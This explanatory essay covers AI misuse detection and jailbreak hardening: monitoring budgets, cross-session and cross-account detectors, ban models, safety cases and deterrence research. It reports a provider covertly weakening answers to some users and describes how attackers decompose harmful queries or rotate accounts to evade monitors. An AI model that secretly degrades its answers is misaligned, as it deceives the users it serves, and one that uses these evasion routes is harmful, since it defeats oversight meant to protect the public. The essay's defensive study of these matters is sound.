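Redwood Research designs a different system for cybercrime, because the harm arises differently. One team might cause a biological catastrophe with a few hundred answers from a model. Hacking already employs thousands or tens of thousands of people, so a model that is not vastly better than they are does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. Redwood suggests that limiting cybercrime queries to 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, assuming average damage of $1,000 per query. A provider could therefore miss many individual criminals and still meet the target.

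The practical conditions are worse, though. A provider can leave virology out of its main model, but it probably cannot leave out the knowledge that hackers use, since programmers need it too. Monitoring must therefore cover the main service and stay cheap. Weak models would read everything, stronger ones would read a random sample and whatever looked suspicious, and humans might audit the most suspicious 0.01 per cent. The provider might also be unable to demand identity documents from every customer, which would make bans less effective and prosecutions less likely. Redwood's fallback is to estimate the total damage and require identity checks if the damage grows too large.

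The assumption about labour has held up less well than the rest. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, note that language models can now find thousands of severe software vulnerabilities. Exploiting one such flaw in widely used software could do far more than $1,000 of damage per query. Some cyber misuse may therefore need the stricter standard that Redwood reserved for biology.

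Monitoring the main service also means reading ordinary people's conversations, and Redwood accepts that privacy concerns might block the plan. It suggests removing some personal details before an audit, but generally favours telling users that queries to powerful models are not private, much like emails sent to a contractor. That comparison is less convincing for people who use a chatbot to discuss their health or their marriage. It fits the biology endpoint better, because customers there know in advance that they will be monitored.

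Redwood also concedes that customers who train the model further on their own data might add knowledge that the monitors lack, so it considers allowing this only under large corporate contracts. None of the proposal helps with open-weight models. For these, Redwood proposes that no model that makes bioweapons much easier to build should be released openly, at least until defences improve. That requires every capable developer to cooperate, which a provider cannot achieve by monitoring its own users.

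### Monitoring the whole history

Redwood's calculation assumes the monitor has a small chance of recognising each harmful query. But some queries are harmless individually and dangerous only in combination. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT a series of separate questions without directly asking how to build a bomb. In such cases the provider has to judge the user's history as a whole.

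To test this, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues generated thousands of questions and kept 50 in biology that well-guarded models refused, weak models got wrong and strong unguarded models agreed on. They split these into harmless-looking parts, did the same with ordinary biology questions, and measured how well a detector could tell the two sets apart. They used AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A filter trained on examples of these attacks scored only 0.76 when it judged one query at a time.

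One defence keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries and uses a model to evaluate them together. Using this history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a fairly large open-weight model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller trained filter. The history therefore seems to help most when the model is capable enough to interpret it.

A detector with an AUC of 0.86 is still a poor basis for punishing anyone. Set to catch 90 per cent of harmful cases, the detector had a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of only 13 to 19 per cent, so more than four in five flags were false. That proportion would be higher on a service where misusers were rarer than in the test. The method did have a clear advantage over single-query checks, because its precision stayed in that range even when harmful queries were very rare in a misuser's history, while theirs fell almost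 to zero.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, track what users have obtained and ignore how suspicious they sound. Experts first write a checklist of the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model reads the assistant's answers and ticks the components they contain, which gives a row of ones and zeros, v. The user's record after n sessions is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

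so a component stays ticked once any session has supplied it, and harmless sessions in between cannot dilute the record. The system flags the user when the ticks cover a large enough share of any one checklist.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The first judged each session separately and caught 44.6 per cent of the attacks. The second read the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history and caught 72 per cent. The third, Magnet, caught 75 per cent. Looking beyond a single session greatly improved detection, but the difference between the last two detectors is at most ten cases and may be due to chance.

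All three had a precision of about 95 per cent, which looks far better than the 13 to 19 per cent in the earlier study. Much of the difference probably comes from the harmless examples each study used. Isak and Dressman took many of theirs from a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, few of which resemble an attack. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues used biology questions on neighbouring subjects, which are closer to what a working virologist would ask. Magnet also covers only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and it was tested on just two, phishing and a simple incendiary device.

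Giving a detector the entire log does not ensure that it catches attacks spread across sessions. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a detector that read everything lost about half its recall (the share of attacks it catches) on attacks visible only across sessions, even though the log was short enough for the model to read in full. A detector that read each session alone also lost about half. The best detector kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments in memory, but the test contained only a dozen attacks of this kind.

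### Linking evidence across accounts

All these user-level methods require knowing which sessions belong to the same person. Magnet assumes that the attacker stays on one account and does not adapt to the monitoring. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues make a similar assumption about accounts, but argue that switching accounts takes money and effort and can itself look suspicious.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tried to detect misuse without relying on a stable account. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and uses it to group the request with similar ones from all users. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a second model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign.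 Few requests reach this stage, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99 per cent of traffic.

The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each spread over several accounts, among harmless conversations. Like Redwood, they counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
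|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-context | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-context | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helped in both settings, but it caught well under 99.4 per cent of attacks. False alarms were also more than ten times as frequent as the 0.1 per cent that Redwood allowed for, though Redwood counted queries and this study counted conversations. Both monitors did worse in the larger crowd, and a real provider's crowd is far larger than 100 to one.

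For two months, six testers who had full knowledge of how the monitor worked attacked successive versions of it, using 1,159 user names. They found ways to delay its review, and also found that ambiguous cases stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks that it was not built for, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to try variants of it under several accounts. This matters for the independence assumption because reusing a method helps an attacker as long as the monitor misses it, but also leaves a pattern that a system looking across accounts can find.

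Researchers disagree on how far providers can take this approach without knowing who their users are. *TwinGate* (2026), a defence built for traffic that providers cannot trace to individuals, outperformed earlier methods in its own tests. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that when a provider could not tie requests to one person, none of ten policies stopped misuse while keeping false blocks tolerable. They name reliable identity linkage as one possible remedy.

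## The case for doing both at once

Hardening and detection cover each other's weaknesses, and supporters of doing both also argue that each makes the other more effective. Attackers fail more often against a hardened model, and each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to detect them.

Anthropic took roughly this view when it released Fable 5. The company said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose identity checks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), so that people who lose access for repeated jailbreak attempts cannot easily return.

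### Succeeding before a ban

Suppose someone keeps trying until a jailbreak works or the provider bans them. Let q now be the chance that an attempt works (in Redwood's calculation it was the chance of catching a query), and let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. The person succeeds at once with probability q. With probability (1 − q)(1 − d) they fail, escape a ban and are back where they started. If P is their chance of succeeding before a ban, then

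P = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)P

and solving for P gives

P = q / (q + (1 − q)d)

The table uses invented values. The last column shows the chance that someone who can open a new account after each ban succeeds with at least one of ten accounts.

| Provider's choice | q | d | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| Hardening only | 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% | 84% |
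| Better detection only | 0.10 | 0.50 | 18% | 87% |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2% | 18% |

If d is zero, P is 1 however small q is. At q = 0.01, a persistent attacker needs 100 attempts on average, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate. Some detection is therefore essential unless the model is perfectly robust.

The effects of hardening and detection multiply in the attacker's odds of succeeding before being banned, which are q/(1 − q) divided by d. In the example, hardening divides these odds by 11 and better detection divides them by 10, so together they divide them by 110. The odds go from about 2 to 1 in the attacker's favor to about 50 to 1 against.

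Having one measure in place does not always make the other worth more. The case for doing both is strongest where banned people can easily come back. Among 100 attackers with ten accounts each, hardening alone stops 16 who would otherwise have succeeded and better detection alone stops 13, but the two together stop 82. When each attacker has only one account, hardening alone stops 52, and adding better detection stops only 15 more because few are left to stop.

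A model that is very hard to jailbreak can also make up for poor detection. Hendrycks and colleagues mention systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. If one attempt in 20,000 works, and only one failed attempt in 1,000 leads to a ban, an attacker with one account has only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned.

Real attackers differ from the one in the formula. Someone who has copied a working jailbreak starts with q close to 1 and hardly ever fails, so the provider has to catch them while they are succeeding, as Redwood proposes. But d should rise as failures accumulate. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. That pattern is hard to explain innocently, whereas a single refused prompt could be a misunderstanding.

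Raising d also puts innocent users at risk, because some of the failures will be harmless requests that the filter blocked by mistake. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions, and many of the sessions that triggered them were presumably innocent. As with Redwood's monitors, a provider can safely raise d only if it looks more closely at an account before deciding whether to ban it.

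Detection can improve hardening in return. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company used lessons from each operation it disrupted to strengthen its safeguards. All but one of the misuse cases in that report involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos. This is consistent with stronger safeguards driving misusers away, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months covered.

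Having several layers also helps because any one of them can be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's blocking filters. A provider that relied on those filters alone would have had no protection on that traffic.

### A safety case that counts both

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could combine hardening and bans in one estimate of risk. Their hypothetical developer trains its model to refuse, checks identities, and runs filters that block and log harmful requests. It suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. If they continue, it warns them, then bans them, and in the worst cases a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough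 for a novice, and retrains its model and filters on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

The developer tests the bans separately from everything else. In the main evaluation, a team of testers tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer tracks how many answers they get and how long they spend. The developer doesn't ban these testers, because bans would reduce the time they spend looking for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score, so they still have a reason to be careful.

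The size of that penalty comes from the separate test, which measures how long a banned user takes to return. The people running that test cannot break the law, so experts adjust the result to account for criminal methods. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of checks. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical.

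The combined result is E(r), the delay that safeguards add to getting r answers. To turn that delay into an estimate of how much harm the AI adds, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The "willingness to pay" distribution, f(t), describes how much time people are prepared to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across these people. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model and with no model, and the difference is the uplift.

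In this invented example, the safeguards cost every attacker two months:

| Time the person will spend | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 30% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 12 months | 20% | 8% | 20% | 18% |
| Average | | 2.45% | 8% | 4.45% |

The unprotected AI model adds 5.55 percentage points to the average chance of success and the protected one adds 2, so the safeguards remove nearly two-thirds of the uplift. All the remaining uplift comes from the people who would spend a year on an attempt, because a two-month delay hardly affects them. A longer delay would help, but an arrest would help much more. The risk model leaves out any benefit from arrests the developer makes possible, because it includes only AI's effect on the time an attempt takes.

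Most of the inputs are expert guesses. Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts, the damage from each success, the time people will spend, and the chance of success without AI. They also estimate the chance of success with an unprotected model and how many harmful requests a novice would make per day, though they can base these two estimates partly on tests of the model's capabilities. Only E(r) comes mainly from measurement, but the developer must still extrapolate from a limited number of testers and account for illegal methods. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that it is still better than no model, and that developers can choose cautious values, though too much caution would produce false alarms that burden companies needlessly.

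The tests continue after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks. If the results indicate that risk will exceed the agreed threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. Risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices needed a long time to make use of the model's help.

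They call the one-month limit arbitrary, and the three months depend on the example values they chose. They also assume that a newly released jailbreak does not prompt more people to try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news. Their most important assumption is that causing harm takes a long time. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic similarly expected a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. But it acknowledged that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, and said it had no confident view on this. If that is possible, a month is far too long and the provider has to rely on blocking the first request.

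### Where the two compete

Hardening and detection may reinforce each other, but they draw on the same resources. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to back up its real-time filters with more powerful classifiers that would search for jailbreaks afterwards. By February 2026 it had given this offline monitoring a lower priority because the results were not actionable enough. It kept improving its real-time filters and was running a bounty programme, with more than 100 active participants a month, that offered up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

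Anthropic changed course in June, when it launched Fable 5. It began requiring business customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. The rule affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, whose conversations Anthropic had not been storing. Nothing changed for consumers, because the company already kept their data.

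Many of those organisations objected. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the policy posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not, and in August it began testing a system that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the text. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Microsoft restricted internal use of Anthropic's models because of the policy, which Anthropic abandoned in less than three months.

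Anthropic's replacement stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, then alert the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, without data retention. The company accepted weaker detection in the meantime, even though it had called retention essential.

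This arrangement suits a bank, which wants to catch a rogue employee or a thief using its access key. It would be useless if the customer itself were misusing the model, because the customer would be investigating itself. The provider therefore has to choose carefully which customers qualify.

Hardening also drives away customers, since people dislike refusals, but a provider can see how often its filter refuses people and adjust it. The damage monitoring does to a provider's business depends partly on what rivals do, so a provider may monitor less than it thinks wise.

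### Blocking openly or in secret

The two approaches also conflict over what to tell the user. A provider that spots a suspicious request can refuse openly, which prevents the harm but warns the attacker. It can instead answer as usual and log the request, which preserves evidence but helps the attacker. Or it can secretly give a worse answer, which withholds help without warning the attacker but deceives the user.

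A warning matters because attackers learn from it. Suppose that q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, starts at 0.01 and doubles with each open refusal. If d, the chance that an attempt leads to a ban, is 0.05, this learning raises the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban from 17 per cent to 77 per cent. If d is 0.5, the chance rises only from 2 per cent to 6 per cent, because most attackers are banned before they have learned much. A provider that bans quickly can therefore be open about its refusals with little added risk, while one that rarely bans anyone has more reason to conceal them.

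Answering suspicious requests while silently logging them makes sense when the answers are of little use to the person asking and the evidence is valuable, as when investigators are tracing a fraud ring. It is a bad way to handle a request for a biological weapon, because the answer may do damage that the evidence can't undo.

Anthropic tried the secret approach in June 2026 with people using Fable 5 to build advanced AI models. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that it also added a technical barrier because enforcing the ban through safeguards avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", which is the usual argument for hardening.

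Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the original 319-page system card described measures that would make the model less effective at such work without telling the user, which was the controversial part. When Fable 5's biology or cybersecurity filters triggered, by contrast, users saw a notice that a weaker model had taken over. Anthropic expected the hidden measures to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

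AI researchers and developers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it anti-science. The company apologised within two days and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go openly to the weaker Opus 4.8, and developers using the API get a reason for the refusal.

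*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation of the trade-off between visible and hidden safeguards. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so the company can release it sooner and it catches fewer innocent people. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. Willison welcomed the openness but wanted the company to drop this category of refusal.

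Others objected only to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep competitors from using its best model for this work, but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. Anthropic also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

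The critics were right about the secrecy. A researcher who gets an open refusal can complain, rephrase the request or use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks and has no reason to appeal. The harm also reaches well beyond 0.03 per cent of traffic, because anyone who gets a poor answer now has to wonder whether it was deliberate. Secrecy would be easier to justify against someone planning an attack, but a filter that cannot reliably identify such people would also deceive innocent users.

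A provider can avoid most of this conflict by publishing its rules, announcing that it monitors for misuse, and telling users whenever it blocks a request, without revealing which patterns lead it to investigate an account. The announcement is also necessary for deterrence, because monitoring can only deter people who know about it.

### How to split a budget

A provider should spend its next dollar on either hardening or detection, whichever would prevent more harm, and keep shifting money between them until a further dollar would prevent equal harm in either place.

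In the ban formula, halving q and doubling d have almost the same effect. If the attacker starts with a 69 per cent chance of success, halving q lowers it to 51 per cent and doubling d lowers it to 53 per cent, so the provider should choose whichever is cheaper. But d cannot rise above 1, where every failure leads to a ban. At that point the attacker's chance with one account is q, and better detection cannot lower it further. The provider can then harden the model again or make it more difficult for banned attackers to return. If the attacker in the example who faces both measures could get only five accounts instead of ten, their chance would fall from 18 per cent to just under 10 per cent, about the same as if the provider had halved q.

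Nobody can yet do this calculation for a real service. A provider can estimate q by paying testers, though q will differ between biology and fraud. Estimating d is much harder, because the provider would need to know how many failed attempts it never recognised as misuse. Planting its own testers among real users would help, but only if they behaved like real attackers.

The provider also doesn't know what further spending will achieve. Anthropic's filters became far cheaper to run because its researchers found a better design, which nobody could have predicted from earlier spending. A year of work on monitoring might produce a similar advance or nothing usable.

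Clymer and colleagues' model helps a developer compare two safeguards against the same threat. The number of attempts and the damage from each success multiply both results equally, so the developer can leave them out. They do matter when the developer has to choose between a better biology filter and more fraud investigators, because it has to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a steady stream of thefts. It also has to weigh the harm to innocent people, and there is no obvious way to compare a refused question, a lost account and a month of stored conversations.

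The model may also understate the value of detection because it treats the number of attempts each year as fixed. If the threat of punishment keeps some people from trying, better detection reduces the number of attempts as well as their chance of success. The size of this effect depends on how strongly people respond to the risk of punishment.

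## What crime research says about certainty, severity and speed of punishment

For more than half a century, researchers have studied how people respond to the risk of punishment. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary crime, such as burglary, drunk driving and gun violence, so it applies to jailbreak misuse only where the two are alike in relevant respects.

Cesare Beccaria, an Enlightenment philosopher, argued that a moderate punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one if offenders know they cannot escape it. In *Deterrence*, a review of the modern research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the consequences. This is a narrower version of Beccaria's claim because it concerns apprehension rather than punishment, and the police can catch someone whom no court punishes.

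The certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. For an ordinary crime,

P(punished) = P(caught) × P(prosecuted if caught) × P(convicted if prosecuted) × P(sentenced if convicted)

For jailbreak misuse, the corresponding steps are detecting the misuse, identifying the person and imposing a sanction. If a provider detects 40 per cent of misusers, identifies half of those it detects and penalises half of those it identifies, a misuser has a 10 per cent chance of a penalty. Raising any one of these rates by half increases that chance to 15 per cent. These improvements are equivalent under the decision rule, but Nagin does not treat them as equivalent because each step has its own consequences for the offender. Someone who is arrested can lose a job or the respect of their family even if the prosecutor drops the case, and these informal consequences may be far worse than the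 legal ones.

Almost all the evidence for certainty concerns the first step, being caught. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US National Institute of Justice, reports no evidence that raising the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment adds to deterrence, but this may be because few people have tested it. *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) notes that few studies measure all the steps, although they can change independently. In Germany, the share of suspects convicted in court fell from 64 per cent in 1981 to 42 per cent in 2008, mainly because prosecutors dropped more cases. A provider could likewise get better at detecting misuse while acting on less of it.

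### Heavier punishments

Early studies compared crime rates and punishments across US states. These comparisons could not show whether punishment was reducing crime or crime was changing punishment, or separate deterrence from incapacitation. Nagin relies instead on five later studies.

The study that found a large effect concerned unpaid fines. New Jersey's courts set up Project MUSTER to get people on probation to pay what they owed. *The Miracle of the Cells* (Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, 2008) tested the programme in a randomised trial and found that an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin points out that the researchers named the effect after the cells, not after certainty. The threat worked both because jail was nearly certain for those who didn't pay and because they didn't want to go there.

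California's "three strikes" law of 1994 imposed a sentence of 25 years to life for a third felony, even a minor one, on anyone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies ("strikes"). Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had stood trial for a second strike but been convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes, but the cost of imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the value of preventing those crimes.

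Even the 20 per cent is doubtful. Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, reanalysed the data and found that the two groups differed from the start. People with two strikes averaged 7.57 earlier arrests, and the others averaged 8.53. The apparent effect was also largely confined to drug crimes, with essentially none for the main violent and property crimes, and it would be odd if a life sentence deterred drug dealers but not burglars.

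The other three studies found no deterrent effect. Under Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences than under state law. Raphael and Ludwig compared adult with juvenile homicide arrests, and Richmond with cities where gun homicide had followed a similar trend. They found no difference that the policy explained.

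Lee and McCrary studied young people in Florida as they turned 18 and began to face adult courts. The expected time in custody after an arrest more than tripled at that age, but offending fell by only about 2 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young Americans to study the same transition. When young men reached the age at which adult courts would try them, their own estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but the survey found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

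Nagin infers that short sentences deter some people who would offend if there were no punishment, but that adding years to a long sentence deters few more, if any. This may be because offenders tend to give the future very little weight, which Entorf discusses as present bias. If each year in prison matters half as much to someone as the year before it, and the first year counts as 1, then a five-year sentence counts as 1.94 and a ten-year sentence as 2.00. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten then adds only 3 per cent to its deterrent value, while doubling the chance of serving five years doubles that value.

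Italy provides at least one exception. In August 2006 it released about 22,000 prisoners early, on condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Two people released on the same day could therefore face different penalties for the same new offence. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that a 10 per cent longer prospective sentence led to 7.4 per cent fewer convictions. The people facing longer penalties had also spent less time in Italy's overcrowded prisons, which might explain some of the difference, but Roodman thinks deterrence is the likelier explanation. These former prisoners knew exactly how much extra time they would serve if they reoffended, whereas few people know the penalty for a crime they have never been convicted of.

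### More police

Research on policing gives more consistent results. Some of the best evidence comes from sudden changes in policing that were unrelated to the crime rate. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, while crimes like fraud, which visible police do less to deter, were less affected. During terror alerts in Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003, the number of police around the National Mall reportedly rose by 50 per cent, and crime there fell.

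Where the police go matters as well as how many there are. In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd picked some of these hot spots at random and roughly doubled patrols there, and total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 per cent. In a review of nine such evaluations, Braga found significant reductions in crime in seven and no sign that much crime had moved to nearby areas.

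Economists summarise these effects as elasticities, the percentage change in crime that follows a 1 per cent change in something else. Entorf gives a typical figure of −0.3 for police, so 10 per cent more police would mean about 3 per cent less crime. Entorf also cites an older survey of 20 studies, in which the median elasticity was about −0.7 for the probability of punishment and −0.4 for its severity. Those studies compared places at a single time, so they share the weaknesses of the early research, but even if their estimates are accurate, they do not show that severity is irrelevant.

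Chalfin and McCrary call the evidence for deterrence mixed overall. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to the availability of attractive legal work. In the decision rule, legal work is part of V. A programme that gives security researchers approved access to a less restricted model works in a similar way, since it offers them a better option than jailbreaking.

Police can deter by catching offenders after a crime or by being visibly present before one. Nagin calls officers in the second role sentinels and thinks they account for most of the deterrence. Faster responses to emergency calls and better investigations seem to do little to raise the chance of an arrest. AI providers' enforcement looks much more like investigation than patrol, so it may deter less.

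The research on sentinels also doesn't separate detection from hardening. A police officer on the corner raises p, the chance of a penalty, but also lowers S, the chance of success, because a robbery attempted there will probably fail. Some of the best evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime may therefore be evidence that making crimes harder to complete deters it.

### Whether severity has had a fair test

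Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, argue that researchers have underrated severity because they used the wrong equations. If police arrest 40 per cent of offenders, courts convict half of those and the average sentence is ten years, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10, or two years. In theory, offenders respond to that product. Many studies instead add arrests, convictions and sentences as separate terms, which amounts to testing whether longer sentences deter people regardless of whether anyone catches them.

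Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 analyses of deterrence. Of the 24 that multiplied certainty by severity, 15 found that severity deterred crime, compared with almost none of those that added the two. They also reanalysed 1970 data from about 30 US states, which an earlier study had used to dismiss severity as a deterrent. When they let certainty and severity interact, longer sentences were associated with less robbery and burglary, though the results for ordinary theft were less consistent.

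In their data, police cleared about a fifth of burglaries, courts convicted about 5 per cent of the people arrested, and those who went to prison typically served about 20 months. The expected penalty for a burglary was therefore about six days in prison. Doubling every sentence would have added only six days, so it is not surprising that researchers have trouble detecting an effect. But the reanalysis compares states at one moment, so it cannot rule out that high crime rates led to shorter sentences, for instance by filling the prisons.

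Becker's model offers another explanation for why certainty seems to matter more, one that doesn't require any mistake in the equations. Raising p by 1 per cent reduces the offender's expected utility in proportion to U(Y) − U(Y − f). Raising the punishment f by 1 per cent reduces it in proportion to f × U′(Y − f), where U′ is the extra satisfaction from a little more money. Certainty therefore has the larger effect if

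[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average slope of the utility curve between being punished and going free. The right side is the slope at the punished end. The average is greater if the curve gets steeper as money increases, which is how economists describe someone who enjoys risk. So offenders may respond more to certainty because they like to gamble. But present bias or ignorance of the penalties would produce the same pattern, and each explanation would call for a different policy. Telling people about a heavy penalty might deter those who don't know about it, but would do little to deter someone who hardly thinks about next year.

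### What people believe about the risk

A threat can deter people only if they believe it. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably but soon began to rise again. The researcher H. Laurence Ross, whose work Roodman describes, thought that publicity had led drivers to overestimate the chance of a breath test and that they had gradually learned it was lower. In 1970 the police gave one test for every 2 million miles driven.

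*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of research on perceived risk, concludes that deterrence often works but that its effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Tyler also cites an estimate that perceived risk has little or no effect on behaviour until it reaches around 30 per cent. If that is even roughly right, raising the perceived chance of a ban from 2 to 10 per cent might have almost no effect.

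It is also unclear whether better enforcement changes the risk people perceive. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gary Kleck* describes a survey of 1,500 adults in 54 large urban counties, where people in places with more police thought the risk of arrest was slightly lower. In *Arrested Development*, Pickett and Roche (2016) say that no study testing for a link between actual and perceived risk had found one. They criticise Nagin for dismissing this research on methodological grounds, and they say it was premature for him and two colleagues to base policy advice on deterrence theory.

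This objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the evidence that police reduce crime. Most adults who answer a survey are not planning a burglary and have no reason to know the local arrest rate. A burglar who sees a patrol car across the street doesn't need to know that rate to be deterred. The objection is stronger against enforcement that nobody can see.

### Swift punishment

Tyler ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity in importance. Nagin is more cautious, because speed is hard to measure and the theory is ambiguous. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but someone facing jail might prefer to serve the time sooner. The main reason to expect speed to matter is present bias, since people give more weight to a penalty next week than to the same penalty next year.

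The best-known test of speed is HOPE, a probation programme that began in Hawaii in 2004. A judge warned probationers that every failed drug test or missed appointment would promptly lead to a short jail stay. In a randomised trial that Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported in 2009, police arrested 21 per cent of HOPE probationers for a new crime within a year, against 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. Other courts copied the programme. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues then tested it on about 1,500 probationers at sites in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and in 2016 they reported no significant overall reduction in new arrests.

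Perhaps HOPE's results in Hawaii depended on local conditions, such as the judge or the probation it replaced. The larger trial makes it hard to claim that swift and certain penalties work everywhere. This is a particular warning for AI providers, who could easily copy HOPE's approach because software can suspend an account within seconds of a violation.

### Whether misusers know the odds

None of these studies involved people who misuse AI models, so applying them to misuse takes several assumptions. One is that misusers have some idea of how likely they are to be caught, but they have little evidence for judging this. Unlike a driver who passes a police car, a user cannot see a classifier scanning a prompt or an investigator reviewing an account. The user sees refusals, and may learn of the monitoring only from the terms of service, a news story or a ban.

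People who get away with an offence may also lower their estimate of the risk, according to research that Entorf cites. Someone whose first 50 jailbreak attempts met only refusals could reasonably conclude that nobody was watching, even while the provider was collecting evidence. This is a drawback of silent logging, although the logging helps investigators.

Redwood Research's calculation has the same problem. Its 5 per cent risk per query adds up to 30 per cent by the seventh query and to near certainty over a long project. But a person deciding whether to send one more query may think only about the 5 per cent, so a system that would almost certainly catch them might not deter them at all.

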